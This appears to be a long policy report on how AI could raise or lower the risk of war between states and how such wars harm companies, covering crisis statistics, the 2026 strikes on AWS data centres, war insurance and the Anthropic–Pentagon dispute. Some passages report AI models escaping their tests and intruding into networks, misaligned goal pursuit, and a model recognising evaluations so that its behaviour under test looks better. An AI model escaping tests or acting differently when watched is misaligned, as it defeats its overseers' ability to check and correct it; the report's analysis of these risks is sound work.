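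Six wars per decade are too few to reveal a modest change in the rate of war. If wars start at random at this rate, about three decades in ten will have fewer than four wars or more than eight by chance. If AI raised the rate by a fifth, it would take around 160 years for the extra wars to exceed twice the usual random variation. If AI doubled the rate, six or seven years might be enough. The rate also changes for other reasons, falling from about 6.6 wars per decade between 1946 and 1989 to 5 per decade between 1990 and 2007.

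The historical record is even less useful for estimating the risk of war between great powers, which have not fought one another directly since American and Chinese troops did in Korea. A run of 73 years without such a war would be very likely if the annual risk were 0.1%, and would still happen about one time in 20 if it were 4%. AI could multiply a tiny risk several times, and many years could pass before anyone had evidence of the increase.

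*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, proposes using AI to simulate large numbers of crises and test theories of escalation on them, to make up for the shortage of real cases. This could expose hidden assumptions. But GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in Payne's games depending on whether there was a deadline, so the results of thousands of simulated crises might mostly reflect how the prompts were written.

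### More crises, or more dangerous ones

Since most wars grow out of crises, the yearly risk of war depends on how many crises there are and how likely each is to end in war. If there are n crises a year and each has a chance p of leading to war, the chance of at least one war is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The numbers below are invented.

| Crises a year | Chance that each leads to war | Chance of war in a year | Chance of war in ten years |
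|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.4% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 17% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 14% |

If AI cuts the risk of war in each crisis by a fifth but raises the number of crises from two to three a year, war becomes more likely. To keep the yearly risk the same, AI would have to cut the risk per crisis by a third, from 1% to about 0.67%. But if better monitoring prevents one of the two original crises, the yearly risk falls even if faster weapons make the other 50% more likely to lead to war.

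Many scholars think that drones make governments more willing to start conflicts, because no crew is at risk. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) argues that drones also limit escalation in ways that crewed aircraft cannot. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared to retaliate and then called off the strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. People were flying that drone remotely, but the same reasoning could apply to an autonomous one.

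Wargames usually begin with a crisis already under way, so they can measure only how likely it is to get worse. The experiments with language models have the same limit. The false report about the Chinese ship and the intrusions by models that escaped their tests are better evidence about the number of crises. They suggest that AI will cause some additional crises, though nobody outside the governments and companies involved knows how many near misses there have been.

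### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

American security agencies often divide risk differently. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Converging Risks* (2026), a report funded by the Future of Life Institute, uses their formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat means the actors who might do harm, and their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, in machines or in the institutions that use them. Consequence is the harm that follows. Separating the three helps governments decide where to intervene. During the Cold War, hotlines made the superpowers less vulnerable to misreading each other, while arms treaties limited the damage a war could do.

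One route to war the Federation describes is misinterpretation, in which a government mistakes a malfunction for a hostile act. Analysts may be unable to trace how an AI system reached its output, so the effects of bad data can look like enemy deception. The false report about the Chinese ship was a similar error, but China had done nothing, so the formula gives a risk of zero if threat means hostile intent. The formula works here only if threat includes errors that could set off a clash.

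Suppose 20 false reports a year reach commanders, 5% of them lead to an operation, and each operation kills four people on average. The expected toll is 20 × 0.05 × 4 = 4 deaths a year. Better checking might cut the 5% to 2.5% and halve the toll. But if commanders then felt safe enough to use AI twice as much, and received twice as many false reports, the toll would return to 4. The Federation of American Scientists treats the formula as a rule of thumb and warns that its three terms affect one another in this way.

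Multiplying averages can also understate the risk if errors are more likely to escape notice on the days when they do the most damage. Suppose a state's software makes the same number of errors every day. On the 90% of days when relations are calm, 5% of errors escape notice, and each of those does 1 unit of damage. On the other 10%, during crises, half escape notice, and each of those does 100 units. Averaged over all days, 9.5% of errors escape notice and the damage from each is 10.9 units. Multiplying these averages gives about 1.04 units per error. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.05 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 100, or about 5.05, almost five times as much. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, criticised the formula in 2008 partly because it ignores such correlations.

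The Federation considers shorter decision times the most important way AI could affect stability between nuclear powers. They would make crises more dangerous because governments would have less time to check information, and a government that pauses to check may look weak or indecisive to its opponent.

### The case that AI adds little

The RAND researchers Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak are sceptical about the added risk in their article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025). According to RAND's summary, the six ways are shifts in power that tempt the stronger state to attack, preventive attacks by a state that fears decline, cheaper wars, accidents, bad advice from machines, and social upheaval. If AI caused mass unemployment, for instance, a government might start a foreign war to distract an angry public.

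The usual example of such a war is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, when its military government faced an economic crisis and street protests. But Argentina had claimed the islands for well over a century, and political scientists have not found a consistent link between domestic trouble and war. A government in that position might also cut military spending to pay for welfare, or be too weak to fight.

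The RAND researchers doubt that any of the six would directly trigger a major war. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight add restraint. These restraints have survived the arrival of missiles, satellites and cyberweapons, which is a good reason to expect them to survive AI for some time. But AI may weaken human oversight, so the argument partly assumes what is in dispute. The argument also covers only major wars. The 2026 attack on Iran is broadly consistent with it, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter the attackers.

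Caitlin Talmadge reached a similar conclusion from three Cold War cases in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019). She found little reason to think that new technology is the main driver of otherwise avoidable escalation. It is more likely to be an intervening variable, a link between a deeper cause and its effect. *The People Behind the Guns*, from South Asian Voices, explains that some escalation might be impossible without a certain technology, but the push to escalate comes from politics and strategy.

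AI could make escalation more common even if politics is the underlying cause. Suppose ten governments want to escalate for political reasons, but four of them can do so only with a new weapon. Without the weapon, only six would escalate. Talmadge's cases also concern escalation within wars, so they are weaker evidence about whether AI could start one.

Other sceptics look at who has the technology and how much it can do. *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (Kroenig, 2021) argues that new technology in the hands of the United States and its allies will probably reinforce stability. This is plausible if their rivals mainly need deterring, but less so if those rivals fear an attack. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win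 easily, because enemies adapt. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to race or to launch a preventive attack.

The sceptics make a good case that AI is unlikely to cause a major war in any given year. Their case that the added risk is negligible is much weaker, because almost everything they say could be true even if AI raised the annual risk from 2.0% to 2.4%.

### Can AI help to keep the peace?

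CSIS argues that most writing about AI and war focuses on risks and ethics and neglects how AI could help states bargain. In Fearon's model, a government that knows more about its rival's strength is less likely to demand too much. But CSIS also expects algorithms to help states spot windows of opportunity, which might include good moments to attack.

Some evidence suggests that better information can calm a crisis. In February 2022, Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a special alert. American officials said they saw no significant change in what those forces were doing, and the United States did not change its own alert level. Withorne's *Using emerging technology for escalation management* suggests that satellite images could let people outside government check nuclear threats too. Such checks don't require AI, but AI can search far more images than human analysts can.

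AI could also help verify arms treaties, for example by searching thousands of satellite images for new silos or missing launchers. But satellites can't count the warheads inside a missile, which is one reason the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons provided for inspectors on the ground. That treaty has expired, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that the two countries' strategic weapons are without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972. Unless both governments agree to a new treaty, there is little to verify for the two largest arsenals.

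As for negotiation, a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model write statements that groups of people in Britain with different political opinions could accept. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. In 2020, United Nations mediators used AI-assisted software to consult about 1,000 Libyans online during talks to end the country's civil war.

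Neither case is much like two governments bargaining over territory. The British participants had no armies and little reason to bluff. A mediator's software might help two states find a settlement inside the bargaining range, but it can't make either state keep its promises, so it would do little about a commitment problem.

### Surveys and forecasts

Analysts who reach an overall judgement usually say whether the risk is rising or falling, but don't put a number on it. In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Harold Trinkunas and Herbert Lin see a growing danger that deterrence will fail and crises will escalate, but they also expect some new technologies to help. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, draws on interviews with senior national security leaders and is organised around the state functions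 that AI could strengthen or threaten, such as deterrence.

In 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, partly because of AI in nuclear decision-making, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. After the Cuban missile crisis, the clock stood at 12 minutes to midnight. The setting is a panel's warning, not a measurement, so the change does not mean that the risk is now eight times as high.

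In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked nuclear experts and people with excellent forecasting records how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the forecasters, or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year if the risk is spread evenly. Because the two groups' estimates of the total risk differ fivefold, we can't use them to work out how much of it comes from AI.

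The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, published a survey in early 2025 in which about 40% of the strategists and other specialists who answered expected another world war within ten years. This figure is the share of respondents who expected a war, not the probability of one, and people who are worried about war may be more likely to answer such a survey.

### What government and policy analysts look for

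The terms that intelligence analysts use for probability can be too broad to show a small increase in risk. American intelligence agencies have a standard scale that ties words to probabilities. For example, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "almost no chance" means 1% to 5%. In the crisis calculation, AI raised the yearly chance of war from 2.0% to 2.4%, and both figures fall under "almost no chance" on this scale.

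The agencies' Annual Threat Assessment mainly describes what rivals can do and are trying to do. In the 2025 edition, the agencies expected China's armed forces to use language models for deception and to support cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists cites the 2026 edition in discussing influence campaigns that use convincing AI-made text, audio and video. In the formula's terms, this is mostly information about threat, and it does not show how well American institutions would cope.

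CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) describes misalignment, a vulnerability inside a state's own forces in which an AI system learns to pursue something other than what its developers intended. In its example, researchers trained a program to cross an obstacle course and collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and kept going right. Similarly, a military system might learn to win battles without learning to avoid escalation if its training never forced it to choose between them.

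Misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability because a more capable system may simply pursue the wrong aim more effectively. Misalignment may also be harder to detect. On some tests for misaligned behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5's output indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be taking a test, compared with less than 10% for Sonnet 4. Models tend to behave better when they treat a situation as a possible test, so good results may give false confidence. CNAS thinks misalignment may be more likely to surface in war, where conditions are unfamiliar and enemies try to confuse the system. This is reasonable, but so far researchers have seen the worst behaviour in experiments, not in real use.

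China's armed forces have similar ambitions. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published for suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Some sought software to predict political tensions from news, social media and business data. Others sought help with choosing targets, or with finding American ships and submarines. The Chinese military sees decision-support systems partly as a way to make up for weaknesses among its officers, which gives it a strong reason to adopt them. Those weaknesses also suggest that some users may struggle to question the systems' output.

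Probasco and colleagues conclude that the United States needs to rethink how it signals to China in a crisis. If Chinese software scans public sources for signs of what Washington will do, a senator's angry post or a fake video could influence its assessment in ways no American official intended. A private reassurance between leaders might not enter the system. Their evidence shows what the Chinese military wanted to buy, but not what it has or how well those systems work. Many of the projects were small, with deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably experiments.

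### The US–China talks of 2026

Probasco and colleagues recommend talks with China about decision-support systems but doubt that the two governments will make binding commitments. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) that the two countries discussed AI alongside trade negotiations just before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September.

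At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). According to the White House, they also agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Neither outlet considered the summit a major breakthrough.

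In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the planned dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

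The alert channel could help most if an American model broke into a Chinese network during a test, or the reverse, because one government could warn the other early. But as of 17 November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). It is also unclear whether a chatbot's false report about a ship would count as an AI incident. The officers planning to board the ship did not know at first that AI was involved, so the military memorandum might help more in such a case.

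If the two agreements together cut the risk per crisis from 0.8% to 0.6%, three crises a year would carry less total risk than two at 1%. But both sides would have to use the agreements under pressure, and their record of doing so is poor. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart on a secure line.

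## How can such a war harm a company?

Even a small yearly risk of war matters to a company that a war could ruin. In the first weeks of the war on Iran, debris from an Iranian missile set fire to a luxury hotel in Dubai (Hoffman, 2026, *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). That could have happened in any war within missile range of a city. Iranian drones also hit Amazon's data centres, and Iran gave the American military's use of AI as one reason for that attack. A company therefore has to consider the harm any war could do to it, and the further risks it faces because it builds, hosts or sells AI.

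### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computing power and storage. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, drones directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another struck near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. AWS at first said only that "objects" had hit its infrastructure, and confirmed the drone strikes nearly 36 hours after first reporting a disruption, according to The Stack.

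Heise's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones* reports that 25 AWS services stopped and 34 others had problems. The failures affected basic services such as rented servers, file storage and databases, on which customers build almost everything else. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank reported outages, as did two payment companies and Careem, an app that millions of people in the Emirates use for taxis and food deliveries.

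Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Iranian state media also argued that the sites were legitimate targets because the American military ran AI systems such as Anthropic's Claude on AWS (Abuwasel, 2026, *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*). AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim, and it is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any American military work. Amazon has separate cloud regions for classified American government work, so a commercial site in the Emirates seems unlikely to host such work.

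AI was therefore a stated motive, but Iran might have attacked the sites anyway. On 31 March its Revolutionary Guard threatened the Middle Eastern facilities of 18 American companies, including the bank JPMorgan as well as Microsoft and Google. The list suggests that a company could become a target just by being large, American and within range.

### Why the backups failed

AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate sites that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. The region in the Emirates has three. Many AWS services store copies in all three and can keep running if one fails, but the strikes disabled two.

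The design works well against accidents because they rarely happen in two places at once. If each zone has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing at least two of the three on the same day is about three in a million. But if the daily chance of an attack on several zones at once is 1 in 10,000, such an attack is more than 30 times as likely as the double accident. Adding a fourth zone in the same country would help little, because it would be within range of the same drones.

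AWS told customers to restore their systems from remote backups and move their work to Europe, Asia or the United States, but only those who had such backups and were allowed to use them could do so. Laws meant to give governments more control over data require many banks, hospitals and government agencies to keep theirs inside the country, which tied it to one small area. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes how these customers had to wait for the local sites to recover.

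Abuwasel writes that many of the affected companies had no meaningful presence in the Middle East and did not know that their computing work ran there. This probably happened mostly through suppliers, since AWS's direct customers choose their region. For example, a shop in Lisbon might rent its booking software from a firm that rents servers in Dubai. A war in the Gulf could then close the shop for a day, a risk the owner could not have seen from the shop's own business.

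### What the strikes cost, and who paid

The most often quoted figure for Amazon's loss is $150 million. Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* attributes it to a Forbes report on credits to customers. *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers* (2026) describes the same sum as the estimated cost of waiving usage charges for March. AWS confirmed to the trade publication CSO that it had waived those charges for its region in the Emirates.

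The true cost is higher, because $150 million covers neither repairs nor later months. Tom's Hardware reports that Iran hit the company's sites in the two countries several times during the war. On 30 April AWS said that neither region could support customers' applications, that it had suspended billing, and that a return to normal would take several more months. If Amazon gave up $150 million a month for six months, it would lose $900 million, though the net loss would be smaller because some customers will have moved to its other regions and kept paying.

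Amazon can bear this, since AWS takes in more than $100 billion a year. Abuwasel reports that Amazon's share price rose by about 3% after the attack, and that analysts expected customers to spend more on backups in several regions. Share prices move for many reasons, but it is quite possible for a cloud provider to lose buildings and gain business. But a customer, such as a bank that cannot take payments for two days, gets back only the price of two days' computing, which may be a tiny fraction of what it lost.

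The companies also can't expect much compensation from Iran. During the Spanish-American War in 1898, the United States Navy cut a British company's telegraph cables. A tribunal decided in 1923 that the United States owed the company nothing because cutting the cables was a legitimate act of war. Abuwasel thinks this precedent makes claims over the 2026 strikes very unlikely to succeed.

Providers and customers must then divide the loss. In a case that reached Dubai's highest court in 2017, a company had failed to provide a charter flight because Saudi Arabia closed its airspace during the war in Yemen. The courts held that anyone who signs a contract during a regional war should foresee such disruption, and they made the company bear the loss. Abuwasel expects the courts to treat cloud providers the same way. The argument is weaker for contracts signed before the fighting, and large providers'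 standard terms usually specify another country's law.

### When the law of war allows an attack on a data centre

A data centre does not become a lawful target just because an American company owns it or someone runs AI there. The usual test for a lawful target comes from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but most states regard the test as binding on everyone.

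The legal test for whether a building is a military objective has two parts. The building must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A commercial data centre could meet the first part through its use, for example if it processed drone video for an air force. It might still fail the second part if the air force could switch to another site within seconds.

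Even then, the attacker must do what it feasibly can to verify the target, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. This is difficult when one building serves an army and three banks. Losing a taxi app would count as little civilian harm, but losing a hospital's records could count as a great deal.

On this test, Iran would have needed evidence that these sites were supporting American operations. Fars's statement, if the translation is accurate, reverses the required order, because an attacker must establish a building's role before striking it. The threat against 18 companies fits the law even less well, since the test applies to each building, not to a whole company. A separate objection is that Iran had no right to strike the Emirates or Bahrain at all.

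The law has limited practical value for a company. It may deter some governments, and lawyers can argue over it after an attack. It also gives a company a reason to keep military work in separate buildings, so that an attack on that work would do less harm to other customers and an enemy would have less excuse to attack the buildings that serve them.

### What insurance leaves out

Ordinary property insurance works because few customers suffer a fire in the same week. In a war, one campaign can damage hundreds of buildings that the same insurer covers, so insurers exclude war damage from their policies. The exclusion usually applies to business interruption as well, which means a factory hit by a missile cannot claim for either the damage or the lost sales.

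Moneywise says insurance did not cover Amazon's damage. Its evidence is a remark by Tom Harper, a data centre specialist at the insurance broker Gallagher, that policies typically exclude war. His remark is a good guide to what most companies should expect, but it doesn't show what Amazon's own insurance covered.

Companies that want cover have to buy it separately from specialist war insurers. Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon told Hoffman that $100 million of war and terrorism cover in the Gulf cost $250,000 a year before the fighting and $5 million by early April. If every claim were for the full amount and the insurer had no other costs, those prices would match a yearly chance of destruction of 1 in 400 before the fighting and 1 in 20 by early April. The real chance was probably lower than that, because insurers also charge for uncertainty and for putting so much capital at risk.

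The amount of insurance cover available fell even more sharply than its price rose. Before the war a developer could buy up to $3 billion of cover for a single data centre, but by April the limit was about $100 million. The owner of a $3 billion site could then insure only about a thirtieth of its value, however much they were willing to pay.

Policyholders who had bought early kept their old terms. Peiser estimated that insurers had about $50 billion of war policies active in the Middle East at pre-war prices. Tanker insurers, by contrast, can change the price during a conflict, but a shipowner can also sail away. A data centre's owner can't move it after the first strike, so it is better to buy cover while it still seems unnecessary.

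Cyberattacks make the exclusion much harder to apply. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments blamed on Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drugmaker Merck lost the use of tens of thousands of computers and put its losses at about $1.4 billion. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action". A New Jersey appeals court rejected their argument in 2023 because Merck was a civilian company far from any fighting, and the two sides settled in January 2024.

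Insurers had already begun to rewrite their policies. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks, whether or not there is a war. Disputes over coverage therefore shift from whether an attack counts as war to who was responsible for it.

AI could complicate that dispute. If a model escapes a test and damages a company's network, as OpenAI's model might have done in Australia, no state has backed the attack, so this exclusion should not apply. If a government's own AI agent acts outside its orders, the insurer and the customer could argue for years about whether the state was behind the attack. Merck waited more than six years for its settlement, and a smaller company might go out of business in that time.

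### The loss of chips from Taiwan

A war can harm a company far from the fighting by cutting off its supplies. *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (2022), by the American research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that a blockade of Taiwan could cost companies that depend on its chips as much as $1.6 trillion in revenue a year. In 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a full war would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's output, but this figure is less useful to companies that buy chips because it also includes sanctions, lost trade and the destruction on the island.

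The loss is so large because manufacturers can't finish an expensive product if a cheap chip is missing. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association estimated the losses from a year without Taiwan's contract chipmakers. The chipmakers would lose about $42 billion in revenue, and the makers of electronic devices about $490 billion, or nearly $12 for each dollar of missing chips. This estimate is far lower than Rhodium's, partly because it leaves out losses outside electronics, such as those of carmakers.

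Chip shortages can stop car production even without a war. Car manufacturers cut their chip orders early in the pandemic and could not get enough chips when demand recovered. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the shortage would prevent them from building 7.7 million cars that year and reduce their revenue by $210 billion. Lost revenue overstates the damage because a company that builds fewer cars also buys less steel, but it still has to pay for its factories.

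Reserves and alternative suppliers can keep a company running when a war cuts off its supplies. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, two Ukrainian companies that made about half the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in the lasers that print chips, stopped production. Chipmakers kept working because they had reserves and found other suppliers. A company cannot do the same for advanced processors, because TSMC's factories have few substitutes and new factories take years to build.

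A war over Taiwan would cause all of these losses whatever started it, including the dispute that dates from 1949. AI matters because it has increased the number of companies that need the most advanced chips. The estimates date from 2021 to 2024, so they miss much of the recent growth in AI computing and probably understate the losses a war would cause today.

The harm would also reach companies at different times. A phone maker could run out of processors within weeks or months. A law firm that uses a chatbot would notice little at first, since chips already in data centres would keep working. Later it would probably face higher prices or limits on use, because cloud providers could no longer add computing power.

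### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also suffer from a dispute with its own government over how to fight. Anthropic had supplied Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. It had loosened its usual terms for them, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Amodei refused on 26 February, two days before the attack on Iran. The military reportedly still used Claude in that attack. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March Hegseth formally named the company a "supply-chain risk", a legal label that lets the government exclude a supplier. The Pentagon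 then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the Pentagon's reasons as the court described them. Besides the refusal, officials pointed to Anthropic's ability to change how its model behaves. They also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made them doubt that the software would keep working. Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

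Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no real basis to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model (ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that she permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures against the company.

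On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The 2018 law at issue defines supply-chain risk more broadly, and the majority held that a company can create such a risk without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever.

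Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for deception and sabotage, not for a supplier openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

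The Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's tools before the courts had finished. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the fast-tracked move to other models. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Even if Anthropic eventually wins in court, it will have to regain a customer that has already paid to replace it.

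Other customers may leave too. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise government contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor could reasonably decide that stopping is cheaper than proving that no one used Claude on a Pentagon project. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that the dispute could significantly harm its reputation however the courts decide (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

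Governments have always pressured arms suppliers, but part of this dispute is specific to AI. A developer keeps changing its model after a sale and can build its own rules into how the model responds, whereas a truck maker has no say in how its truck drives ten years later. The government's lawyers told Judge Lin that models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate the way it evaluates hardware. As an army comes to depend more on a model, it will be less willing to accept a supplier with its own views on war.

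### The companies that signed

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) names them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon said that using several suppliers would keep it from depending on one. Having several suppliers also makes it much easier to replace a company that objects.

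Some of these companies have principles similar to Anthropic's. Google's contract reportedly states that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control. But the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Anthropic wanted its limits to bind the Pentagon, whereas Google apparently accepted wording that it could not enforce during an operation.

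Signing the agreements avoids the harm that Anthropic suffered and may bring in a lot of money. It could also give an enemy a better argument for attacking the company's buildings. Amazon signed two months after Iran cited American military AI to justify striking Amazon's data centres. But refusing to sign offers little protection. Iranian media cited Claude as a reason for the strikes just after Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon, and the data centres that were hit belonged to Amazon.

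### When the enemy is also a customer

A general-purpose model can help anyone who manages to open an account. An actor linked to Iran has used Claude to compile data on American naval forces. Much of this kind of data is publicly available, so the model may have saved time without revealing anything secret. Anthropic disclosed a more serious case in November 2025, in which a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few.

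Investigators have repeatedly found American chips in missiles and drones that Russia fired at Ukraine, although the manufacturers had not sold them to Russia's army. A chipmaker can't see who uses its chips once a distributor resells them, but a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can watch for suspicious use and close the account. Governments and courts may therefore expect more of the AI company, and blame it more readily if it fails to stop misuse.

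A company that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot later cut off a user. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had built a military chatbot on Meta's Llama. Meta said its terms prohibited this, but it could not take the model back.

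## What do companies' risk documents say about war between states?

American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to warn investors about the main dangers to their business. These warnings, called risk factors, appear in securities filings. They mostly concern harm to the company, and they describe war as a threat to its income. A company's possible contribution to a war belongs in two other kinds of document. Frontier safety frameworks, which set out how AI developers test models for severe dangers and act on the results, leave war out almost entirely. Usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a company's products, address war mainly through rules on weapons.

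### What Anthropic told investors

The most discussed recent filing is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Risk factors take up about 94 of its roughly 300 pages, according to Nolan.

The most concrete warning about war concerns Taiwan. According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, Anthropic told investors that military conflict, a blockade or economic coercion in the Taiwan Strait could severely disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*, adds that Anthropic's computing depends on only a few chip and memory makers, mainly in East Asia.

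A war could also leave Anthropic with bills it cannot reduce. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended filing shows $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, though revenue has been growing fast. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) explains that some contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, and that missing certain payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements. Customers can cut their use fairly quickly, so if a war caused a recession, Anthropic could lose income within months and still owe its suppliers.

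Insurance might not cover the damage if AI contributed to a war. Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic incident involving AI. That warning is about accidents and misuse, but insurers also usually exclude damage from war.

Anthropic comes closest to describing a contribution to conflict in a sentence about inequality. Nolan quotes its warning that AI could further concentrate power and wealth, both within and among countries, and that this could "destabilize the geopolitical order". In the bargaining model, such a shift in power can lead to a preventive attack. But the sentence is about AI in general and does not mention war or anything Anthropic might do to cause one, so an investor could not use it to estimate a loss.

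In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI improve AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Hendrycks and Khoja proposed using the start of such a process as the signal for a rival state to consider sabotage. No government is known to have adopted their proposal. A rival government that did would treat Anthropic as a target if the company succeeded at what it has told investors it must do. Zhou reports that Anthropic already describes its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, as valuable targets for state-sponsored spies and thieves.

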